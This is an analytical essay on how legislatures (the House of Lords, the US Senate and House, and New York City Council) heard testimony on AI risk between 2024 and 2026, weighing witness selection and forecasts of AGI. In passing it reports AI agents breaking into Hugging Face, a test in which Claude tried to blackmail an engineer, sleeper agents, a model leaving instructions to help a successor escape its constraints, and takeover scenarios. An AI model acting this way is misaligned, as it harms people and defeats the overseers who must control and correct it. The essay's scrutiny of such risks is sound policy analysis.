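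The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Lord Vallance replied for the new government to recommendations addressed to the previous Conservative government. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, praised the report as thorough but criticised its judgement on existential risk and its three-year horizon, citing Geoffrey Hinton. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but thought the risk still needed a regulatory response.

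Strasburger's objection to the three-year period is still strong, even though the committee also looked ten years ahead and told the government to monitor every possibility. Bengio had warned senators that governments need years to prepare. By the time a danger falls within a three-year planning period, it may be too late to pass a law about it.

### Choosing between forecasts

The committee had a duty to report, so it had to choose between forecasts and settle on a likelihood and a date, but it could do so by deciding which evidence to quote, without reconciling the forecasts. To reconcile Russell's view with Blunsom's, it would have had to go back to both men, which the procedure allowed but did not require. It had more than four months between their session and publication. During the inquiry, the committee wrote to ministers for details of what they were doing about nearer risks. It could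 also have written to Blunsom to ask when he expected AI to plan as people do, or to Russell to ask why some of his colleagues thought there were only five years left.

A written judgement is still worth more than the Senate's unexamined answers, partly because others can find its mistakes. Schumer's closed forums left no transcript to check his summaries against. The Lords left out the five years Russell mentioned, but they published the transcript in which he mentions them.

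## Former employees and company representatives: the US Senate in 2024 and New York City Council in 2026

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley held the last of their subcommittee's six hearings on AI. They had questioned the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. This time they called four people who had left large AI companies, and no one represented those companies. On 5 October 2026, New York City Council heard three former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four companies also sent representatives, who testified under oath.

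Former employees can describe how a company makes decisions internally, although confidentiality agreements may limit what they say. They are a small and unusual group, since most people who build AI stay in their jobs.

### Four insiders before the Senate

Blumenthal and Hawley announced the panel in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a press release from Blumenthal's office. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. She had never been an employee. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to understand and control AI systems before resigning in February 2024. David Evan Harris had worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

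Margaret Mitchell, who had also attended one of Schumer's forums, testified in a personal capacity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists her by her former job as a Google researcher, but by then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company.

Tech Policy Press published a transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2024). Toner told the senators that the public often treats AGI as science fiction or marketing, while leading companies are seriously trying to build it. She said many people inside those companies thought they might succeed in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. She was reporting their forecasts, not her own, and said she did not know how long governments had to prepare or how hard it would be to control AI smarter than people. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) also focuses on the gap between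 what insiders and outsiders say about AI.

Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years", which would be September 2027. He used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. As evidence of progress, he cited o1, then OpenAI's newest model. He said that OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing contest to winning a gold medal, and that he had trained for years at school for the same contest.

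The two accounts are compatible. Saunders gave the earliest date he found plausible, not the date he thought most likely, so he could have agreed with the insiders who expected AGI in 10 or 20 years. Blumenthal had already simplified the timelines in his opening remarks, where he mentioned 10 or 20 years, then said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". He probably took both ranges from Toner's written statement, but he left out that only some insiders believed the shorter one. He had shortened the witnesses' timelines in much the same way in July 2023.

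### Mitchell's different concern

Mitchell's opening statement focused on how companies built the systems they already had and did not mention AGI. She said developers collected data without consent or payment and launched products without thinking through foreseeable harms. She co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that, as Leach notes, examined the harms of ever-larger models, from bias to energy use. She wanted more research on how training data affects what a model does, and wanted companies to study a system's likely consequences before starting to build it.

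Mitchell's concern overlaps with Saunders's more than their subjects suggest. She told Padilla that building a model was like baking without a recipe, because nobody knew which ingredients produced which results. Saunders said that nobody knew how to make AGI safe. Developers might be better able to make it safe if they understood how data shapes behaviour. The two could still disagree about what to regulate first. A government that expects AGI in three years has reason to focus on a handful of companies, while one that cares most about bias and consent needs rules for thousands of ordinary products.

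Saunders acknowledged in his opening that the witnesses might have "different specific concerns", but said they could find common ground. The first six senators to ask questions did not explore these differences. Durbin asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI, Kennedy asked about labels, licences and liability, and Klobuchar asked about journalism and elections. None of the six asked Mitchell whether she thought AGI was close, or asked Saunders anything, although he was the only witness who had offered his own timeline.

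The five-minute turns were partly to blame. Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, and she said it depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong, as they might well be. This was a good time to ask the other three witnesses how fast they expected progress to be, but Hawley said he wanted to be mindful of the time and used his last question to ask Toner about China.

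Toner left the timeline open, but she argued that her six proposed measures, including independent audits, whistleblower protection and more research on testing, would help whether or not powerful AI came soon. Mitchell supported several similar ideas. Both welcomed the government's new agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic when Padilla asked about them. Senators could pass measures like these without knowing when AGI would arrive. However, Blumenthal and Hawley's framework also included a licensing system, and the case for licensing depends much more on how dangerous the next few models will be.

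### Testimony about a company that was not there

Hawley told the witnesses that executives had previously sat in their seats, made rosy predictions and always seemed to have a financial interest in them. He said the subcommittee could now begin to test those promises. He read Toner Altman's earlier testimony to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and consulted outside experts before releasing it, and asked her whether that was accurate.

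Toner said that this could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. A company, she explained, can keep its promise to involve a safety team and still give that team a product only a couple of weeks before launch. Her answer gave the senators something specific to ask about, which made her a more useful witness than if she had simply accused Altman of lying.

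She was more critical when discussing a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve new products. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Saunders said that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models. He told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he doubted it would be ready in time.

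Nobody from OpenAI or Microsoft was on the panel, so the senators could not ask either company whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses since he left, or whether he had overstated them. Altman had the same advantage when he spoke about OpenAI's safety work to the same subcommittee 16 months earlier, in May 2023, because no former employee was there to contradict him.

### Subpoenas and 14 panels

Julie Menin, the Speaker of New York City Council, tried to have the same legislators hear both accounts. Her hearing followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Council was considering ten bills, with measures including a right to sue AI developers, independent checks on some systems, a "kill switch" to shut down AI that escaped control, and payments to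 whistleblowers. Menin wanted to pass the bills, and Coxon testified at her request, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

She argued that if the companies could talk publicly about the dangers of their technology, they could answer to the city's 8.5 million people. Meta agreed to come in late September. According to Menin in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away even after receiving a subpoena, and sent a letter saying it wanted to work with the city.

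Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta* explained before the hearing that the Council could ask the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena. Two days after the Council announced that it would go to court, SpaceX agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. The threat of a subpoena was therefore enough for four of the five companies, while SpaceX agreed only after the Council had issued one and said it would go to court.

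A subpoenaed company can still send someone other than the person who knows most. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Google and Meta also sent policy staff. Only Anthropic sent someone who tests models for dangers, Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team. None of the four was a chief executive, the kind of witness House members were demanding in Washington. When asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

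The New York hearing was a rare hearing of the full 51-member Council, with 14 panels and dozens of speakers scheduled, according to Dugan in the Wall Street Journal. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reported that it lasted nearly ten hours. That averages about 43 minutes per panel, or about 50 seconds per member, including answers, if all 51 had questioned every panel.

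Coxon seems to have testified before the company representatives did. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* quoted his testimony but said that the firms "will testify", and Dugan wrote that Menin began her questions to the executives with worst-case scenarios like those Coxon had raised. Coxon appeared in person, while the company representatives testified remotely, as did the other two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI) and Alex Turner (Google DeepMind).

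### "More likely than not" and one in three

Coxon told the Council that if companies continued on their current path, it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI, and that this could end in extinction. He gave no probability for extinction in that sentence. CBS News reported that he had previously said AI could destroy humanity by 2030.

A Korean headline about the hearing put the danger at 33%. That figure almost certainly comes from Turner, whom the South Korean news site OhmyNews quotes in English as guessing "AI takeover chances at roughly one in three". Writing this as 33% makes a rough guess look like a measurement. Turner's guess was also about AI taking control from people, not about everyone dying. He said AI systems might use hacking, blackmail, engineered diseases and armed drones to gain control of infrastructure and government, and that by the time people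 tried to switch them off it would be too late.

Turner described himself as relatively optimistic for someone in the industry. Whether he was depends on whom he was counting, since Russell recalled several guests at Schumer's closed forum in 2023 putting their p(doom) at zero. But his remark suggests that he and Coxon knew they disagreed. Coxon's "more likely than not" and Turner's one in three could lead to the same policy, or the gap could come from a specific disagreement, such as whether governments will react in time. The Council could have asked each of them what would halve his estimate.

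If Turner is right that people would try to use a kill switch too late, the Council's switch would fail in the emergency it is meant for. Coxon thought kill switches might help in the short term but wanted companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Kokotajlo also called for a slowdown. He expected AI to carry out whole research projects by itself within one to three years, and said that people would then supervise AI much as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on reports they could not check.

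### Menin asks for a number

Menin asked the four company representatives to quantify the risk from AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario. Dwyer said, "I don't know." She added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control.

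KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage did not matter and said the commitment to safety did. Menin concluded that "no company here" could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic.

Dwyer had good reasons not to give a figure. There is no agreed method for calculating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and Menin's question did not specify an event or a period. A 1% annual risk adds up to about 10% over ten years and 18% over twenty, so Dwyer's three percentages could nearly all describe the same risk over different periods. Even Bourgon, who feared a catastrophe, had attached little importance to an exact number in 2023.

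But Dwyer's own standard requires an estimate. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, OpenAI has to know that the chance is well below 1% before it trains a model. A company that can make an extremely strong case for this can also state an upper limit on the risk, and by Dwyer's reasoning, it should not be training the model if it does not know whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

OpenAI might reply that it can limit the risk from each of its own models but cannot predict what the whole industry will do. That distinction would be reasonable and would explain why Dwyer could not answer a question about AI in general. OpenAI also told the Council in a letter before the hearing that strengthening its safeguards "can mean pausing training" (quoted in CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*). A better question for Dwyer would have been what evidence OpenAI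 needs before it starts training a model, and who can stop the training if that evidence is missing.

Her first answer was therefore defensible, and more candid than an invented percentage, but her second was evasive. The Council needed to know whether the safeguards worked, and Altman had already offered the Senate plenty of commitment to safety in 2023. Graham's statement for Anthropic, quoted in The Indian Express, was similarly general. He welcomed "smart regulation" and said companies had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks.

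Menin also asked about an interview published the day before, in which Altman had said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that as many people as possible should have the technology. Altman's remark is consistent with her earlier answer if he meant scams and lost jobs rather than catastrophes. It remains unclear whether OpenAI would consider a cyberattack that shuts down the city's hospitals for a week an acceptable risk.

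### What the separate panels prevented

By taking Coxon's warning to the companies, Menin did more than the Senate had done in 2023 or 2024, but she could not replace Coxon. He had told the Council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." If that is true, no company can make the case that Dwyer said it should make before training a model. If Coxon had been sitting beside Dwyer, he could have told her so, and she could have said what she counted as control. The disagreement behind Menin's question was much more about control than about percentages.

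Coxon and Graham would have been an even better pair, because both had worked at Anthropic and Graham's job was to look for dangerous behaviour. Kokotajlo had warned that developers might think they had fixed a model when they had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". Graham could have explained whether his tests would detect such a temporary fix, and Coxon, as a former colleague, would have known which of his claims to question.

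The separate panels also kept former employees from having to defend their testimony. Turner accused Google of signing a Pentagon contract with no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. Friend represented Google on another panel, so she and Turner could not debate any answer she gave.

Dozens of people spoke, and it is unclear whether anyone without a company job told the Council that a catastrophe was unlikely. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sent its lawyer Mayu Tobin-Miyaji. EPIC summarised her message as a call to address the harms already affecting New Yorkers. Like Mitchell in 2024, she had other priorities, but that is different from arguing that Coxon was wrong. If only the companies offered reassurance, council members could easily have dismissed it as self-interest. A scientist with no stake in the industry might have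 made some of the same arguments more convincingly.

On 16 October, the Council's technology committee came closer to a direct comparison by hearing from both a company representative and a former employee. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's head of global government affairs, testified by video about the company's safety measures. Devin Kim, the former employee, said the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Menin said she had seen SpaceX's Grok chatbot make sexualised images with her own face within seconds. She decided that the company's testimony was not credible, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*. She could check this dispute by using the product, but legislators cannot check forecasts about systems that do not yet exist in the same way.

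### How much weight to give people who left

The former employees were most persuasive about what they had seen firsthand. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI was reluctant to take security measures that might slow its researchers. Mitchell said that people working on safety struggled to get promoted because nobody can prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024) reports both remarks, which an executive would have been unlikely to volunteer.

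Inside knowledge goes out of date. Coxon had left Anthropic only weeks before he testified, but Kokotajlo based part of his account of the companies' culture on what friends at Anthropic and OpenAI told him. Inside knowledge also does not make someone good at forecasting. Saunders's years at OpenAI left him well placed to know whether employees could copy GPT-4, but less so to know whether AGI was three years away or fifteen. According to Toner, people still inside the companies disagreed about that.

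Selection is a bigger problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and the three most afraid of AI resign and testify. Legislators would hear the same three warnings whether 30 or 800 of the remaining researchers agreed. Staff who think their employer is careful have little reason to leave, and worried staff may stay for the money or because they hope to improve things from within. Menin invited both current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A council would learn more about how common the fear is from an anonymous survey of everyone who works on safety.

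Hawley was right that former employees usually have less money at stake than executives, but they can have interests too. Toner had been on the losing side of a fight with Altman, and Harris had helped write bills on election deepfakes. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Menin's proposal to share fines with whistleblowers would give some future witnesses a financial interest, although it might also encourage people to speak who would otherwise fear losing their income.

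These witnesses are still worth hearing because legislators can check much of what they say. A committee with subpoena power could ask OpenAI for its security records from the period Saunders described, or ask Microsoft who approved the release of GPT-4 in India.

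## Majority control of the witness list in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked senators to license powerful AI models. Republicans now controlled both chambers of Congress and could therefore choose most of the witnesses. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, invited Altman and three other executives: Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD; and Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. The panel had no outside critic, the role Gary Marcus had played in 2023.

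### Four companies on one panel

Cruz wanted to know how Congress could help American companies beat China. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. The witnesses would represent the infrastructure, hardware and software in the AI supply chain, which left no obvious place for an expert on losing control of AI.

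The companies also did business with one another. Su told the senators that AMD had "deep partnerships" with Microsoft and OpenAI, and Smith said that Microsoft's Copilot assistant started with OpenAI's models. An executive has little reason to embarrass a business partner in front of the Senate.

It is unclear whether the Democrats asked for a witness. They had the right to demand a separate day for one, but no Democrat mentioned such a request at the hearing or objected to the panel. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it was a proud moment for the Pacific Northwest to have Smith and Altman there, and she wanted Congress to let the executives "do what they do best". Her staff put that line at the top of a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

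The Senate Commerce Committee's official hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that 22 senators asked questions over three hours, 12 of them Democrats. The Republican majority had chosen the witnesses, but Democrats had more than half of the turns to raise subjects the panel left out.

### A date for AGI

Altman gave the senators no date for AGI in 2023, but this time his written statement said OpenAI was "confident" of reaching it during Donald Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He also recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had said at an earlier Cruz hearing, in 2016, that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away.

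Altman, the head of a leading AI company, predicted AGI within four years. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and took it to mean a system that could handle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, requiring AI to outperform people at most paid work, so his forecast may be less bold than it sounds. William Saunders had used the charter's definition before the Senate eight months earlier.

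Altman did not read it out, and none of the 22 senators asked him about it. He told the committee that his written testimony covered the basics, then departed from his script to describe learning to program in an attic in St Louis. Cruz and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, later reminisced about their own early computers.

Senators did ask about narrower rules, including labels for AI-generated content, independent audits and privacy, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Catastrophic risk first came up as a joke, when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican who had worried about "Terminator and Skynet", said he slept better knowing that these executives were in charge. He then asked them to say in five words or fewer what they needed from the government, and Smith began with "More electricians."

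More than two hours later, John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Altman about the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Altman said he felt "small next to it". He explained that some people used the word for what happens as AI tools start helping to create their own successors, and he recommended "humility and some caution". Many researchers who fear losing control of AI worry about this very process. Fetterman compared the witnesses to Thomas Edison and ended his turn.

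Smith made the clearest reference to mass death when he said, in an answer about chip exports, that the rules might forbid uses of AI such as creating "the next pandemic" or a nuclear weapon. Cruz's next question was about state laws. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi found almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk. That is about right if Sheehy's joke and Fetterman's question are excluded.

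Altman had predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. In a question for the record, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether the government should ban AI that is superhuman at persuasion. Altman replied that OpenAI's systems had "robust guardrails" and were designed not to have an agenda. He did not say whether he would support a ban.

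### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman gave his most quoted answer when Senator Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race with China if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. A summary that thezvi quoted overstated this as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their own systems before release. A company can test a model without needing the government's permission to sell it, and Altman told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

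But the licences Altman proposed in 2023 were a form of prior approval. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, compared Altman's two appearances and asked what had changed.

The questions had changed since 2023, when Blumenthal and Kennedy both brought up human extinction. Cruz asked only about the cost of regulation, and because he described the most burdensome kind, few executives would have told him it was harmless.

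Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, gave Altman a much better opening by saying that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval and asking whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that some policy was good, but added that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. Axios quoted part of this answer without the "no", which made him sound more evasive than he was.

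Altman's change of mind seems to have lasted. In June 2026 he came to Washington and told Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for models (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*). Cruz's wording may have prompted Altman to say "disastrous", but he took the same position a year later without that prompting. His reasons are less clear. thezvi guessed that he was representing his business and fitting in with a new mood in Washington. He may also have learned something about regulation that the senators would have found useful, but nobody asked him about it.

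The narrow panel made it easier for Altman to leave this unexplained. In 2023, Marcus had told the senators when Altman sidestepped a question. In 2025, Su and Smith both said they agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz. When Altman said that 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad", Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did.

The executives did differ on smaller matters. When Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards for AI, three said yes, while Altman said, "I do not think we need it," though he thought it could help. But the other three had no reason to ask Altman why he had given up on licensing. An independent expert might have asked. A senator with a copy of the 2023 transcript could easily have asked too, but none did during the three-hour hearing.

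Altman gave Cantwell a fuller answer in writing when she asked which standards NIST should develop. He said it would be important to improve the science of measuring what models can do, and that NIST could give companies a common vocabulary for safety and security.

### Superintelligence at a hearing about China

Seven weeks later, on 25 June, another Republican chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, held a hearing on competition with China, and this one dealt with superintelligence at length. Moolenaar, who led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted to examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025).

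His three witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy; and Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre and now handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, brought up AGI before any witness had spoken. The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), records him playing a clip from *The Matrix* and describing "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but he wanted nobody in either country to release such a system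 until they knew it was safe.

Beall told the members that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted America to win it through deregulation, faster military adoption of AI and tighter protection of its technology. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He proposed a classified federal programme to measure that risk, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

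Beall offered members a plan for both beating China and addressing AI risk, so they did not have to choose between the two. This was a shrewd way to present catastrophic risk to people who had come to discuss China. Clark (2025) argued similarly in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the country also had to get safety right.

Mahnken warned of a different mistake, saying that America could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake it. He and Beall disagreed about how much attention those fears deserved, but it is unclear whether they disagreed about how AI would develop. Mahnken thought this was difficult or impossible to predict. Beall gave no date for superintelligence and said only that people in San Francisco expected very advanced AI sooner than anyone was ready for.

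Members of both parties followed up on safety. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally for months before turning harmful. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked about the trade-off between safety and speed. As quoted in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, Beall replied that "regulatory overcorrection" had held back nuclear energy, and that smart guardrails now could prevent a similar overreaction to AI.

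In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes Wildeford, who thought Congress had never discussed AGI as seriously as it did at Moolenaar's hearing. The discussion at the July 2023 hearing was arguably more serious, since Bengio and Russell explained in more detail how people might lose control of AI. But Blumenthal called that hearing to discuss how to regulate dangerous AI, whereas Moolenaar called his to discuss China.

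Majority control of the witness list therefore did not necessarily keep superintelligence out of the hearings. Cruz looked for witnesses from the supply chain, and all of them sold products or services. Moolenaar wanted technologists and people who understood strategy, and some who fit that description feared losing control of AI. It is unclear which party proposed Beall or Clark. Neither chair called anyone to argue that superintelligence was distant or would be easy to control.

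### One dissenting seat in four

In 2026 Senate Republicans held at least two hearings on AI at which one witness in four differed from the rest. Both accounts come from Legis1, a political news and data service, rather than from committee records, so their details warrant some caution.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired the first hearing, held on 3 March by a Commerce subcommittee that covers science and manufacturing. He called it "Less Hype, More Help". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses worked for companies: Agility Robotics, Siemens and Rad AI, which sells AI to healthcare providers. The fourth was Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

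Legis1 presented Muro as the witness who pushed back on the optimism. He reportedly complained that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling its funding for AI research, and he asked for federal support for regional AI clusters. He was criticizing the government for doing too little to promote AI. Somebody who feared a catastrophe might have found his proposals more worrying than those of the Siemens representative, who mainly wanted Congress to treat factory software differently from consumer products. Legis1's account gives no indication that Muro mentioned catastrophic risk and does not identify the party that invited him.

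The strongest reported call for safety rules came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which was not a witness. The group, which had criticised Schumer's closed forums, sent the committee written comments the day before the hearing, urging it to adopt formal safety standards. Senators could read the comments but not question the group or ask the four witnesses to debate it.

The second hearing took place on 11 June in the Senate Banking Committee. The witnesses were Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies; David Feith of the Hudson Institute; Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute; and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute (Legis1, 2026). Flynn was the only industry witness, and the other three came from research organisations. Legis1 judged that Feith and Rinehart largely shared the administration's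 dislike of regulation, which suggests that a majority can build a sympathetic panel without filling it with industry witnesses.

Myers West was the only critic. She spoke about the "national security and economic risks of unregulated Big Tech". Those risks could include a catastrophe, and she may have mentioned one in passing, but Legis1 reported nothing from her about human extinction or loss of control. AI Now's 2024 shadow report had also focused on harms AI was already causing.

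Her subject was close to the concerns of Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, who was worried about chip sales to China and companies' borrowing to build data centres. Around the time of the hearing, Warren and Blumenthal introduced a bill to collect data on how exposed financial companies were to AI. Warren had also invited Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, to testify. He declined, and she had no power to compel him.

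These were reasonable things for Warren to investigate, but they show why a witness chosen by the minority may add little to the dispute over AGI. A minority that cares most about debt and export controls will probably choose a witness who can talk about them. A senator could have listened to Flynn and Myers West argue about regulation without learning whether or when either of them expected AGI.

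### Sanders holds his own panel

Bernie Sanders wanted senators to hear warnings about AI, so on 29 April 2026 he hosted four researchers at a 75-minute event in the Capitol, which he streamed to the public. It was almost certainly not an official committee hearing. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes it as a panel and names no committee, and Republicans held the committee chairs.

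The panellists were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and two Chinese experts who joined by video. Zeng Yi led an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chaired China's national expert committee on AI governance. All four agreed that prominent warnings about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated.

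This agreement left room for large differences. Tegmark put the risk well above 20%, but he meant the risk that civilisation would collapse if governments left AI development unregulated, while Hinton's figure was for extinction. People could survive a collapse, and governments could decide to regulate, so the two numbers don't show how far apart Tegmark and Hinton were.

The panellists also had different dangers in mind. Tegmark feared that companies would build superintelligence they could not control. Zeng thought that existing systems already posed catastrophic risks because people overestimated how much the systems understood. These fears lead to different policies, since a ban on superintelligence would not stop a general from trusting a bad targeting program. A sceptic on the panel could have asked Zeng how systems that understand so little might soon outwit everyone, and Tegmark would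 have had to answer too.

At the event, Xue did offer a view that the official hearings on China had left out. He called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and said that they shared an interest in safety research. Cruz and Moolenaar had each organised a hearing around that race, and neither had invited anyone from China. Two Chinese academics cannot establish what their government intends, and Xue held an official advisory post. But members of Moolenaar's committee could usefully have asked him whether Beijing would agree to the narrow talks that Beall had suggested.

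Sanders complained at the event that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. The July 2023 hearing was a serious discussion, though his complaint was closer to the truth for 2025 and 2026. His own panel was serious too, but no Republican helped choose its speakers, and nobody on it argued that the danger was small.

### Twenty-three questions

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, House Democrats asked the majority to hold public hearings. Greg Casar of Texas, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led their letter to the Speaker, Mike Johnson. They wanted the hearings to cover what had caused the recent security incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what rules could prevent a repeat. They also asked for chief executives to testify under oath and for independent experts to explain the dangers.

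Stanciuc pointed out that the decision lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. The minority witness rule did not help Democrats, because it applies only after the majority has called a hearing.

Casar's office also published letters to the companies, with 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. That question was far more specific than anything the Commerce Committee asked Altman about safety in May 2025, but OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

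Speaker Johnson had already met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. On 29 September he had lunch at the White House with Trump and a group of executives that included Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Johnson said afterwards that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate", but did not commit to any legislation. House Democrats were still asking for a public hearing when the lunch took place.

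On the same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on frontier AI without a vote, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given it access to new models at least 45 days before their release. Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. He also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong law "needs to involve both sides".

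Cruz had a fair point about haste, since Warner's bill did not have a number yet. But he chaired the committee that could have examined it in public. He could have invited Warner's supporters and the companies to debate the 45 days, which would have involved both sides more than his 2025 hearing with four executives did.

But views also differed within the parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an article that day calling for mandatory tests of AI models before release. His position was closer to Warner's than to Cruz's, and a witness list divided between the two parties might not have included anyone who shared it.

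### What Democrats plan for January

Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, gaining the subpoena power that Warren and Casar lacked. Most of the investigations they have announced so far concern subjects other than catastrophic risk. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements of what they intend to pursue. None of the six entries dated 24 November to 1 December is about catastrophic risk. Four concern Nvidia or Huang, one concerns Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students, and one concerns technology companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security.

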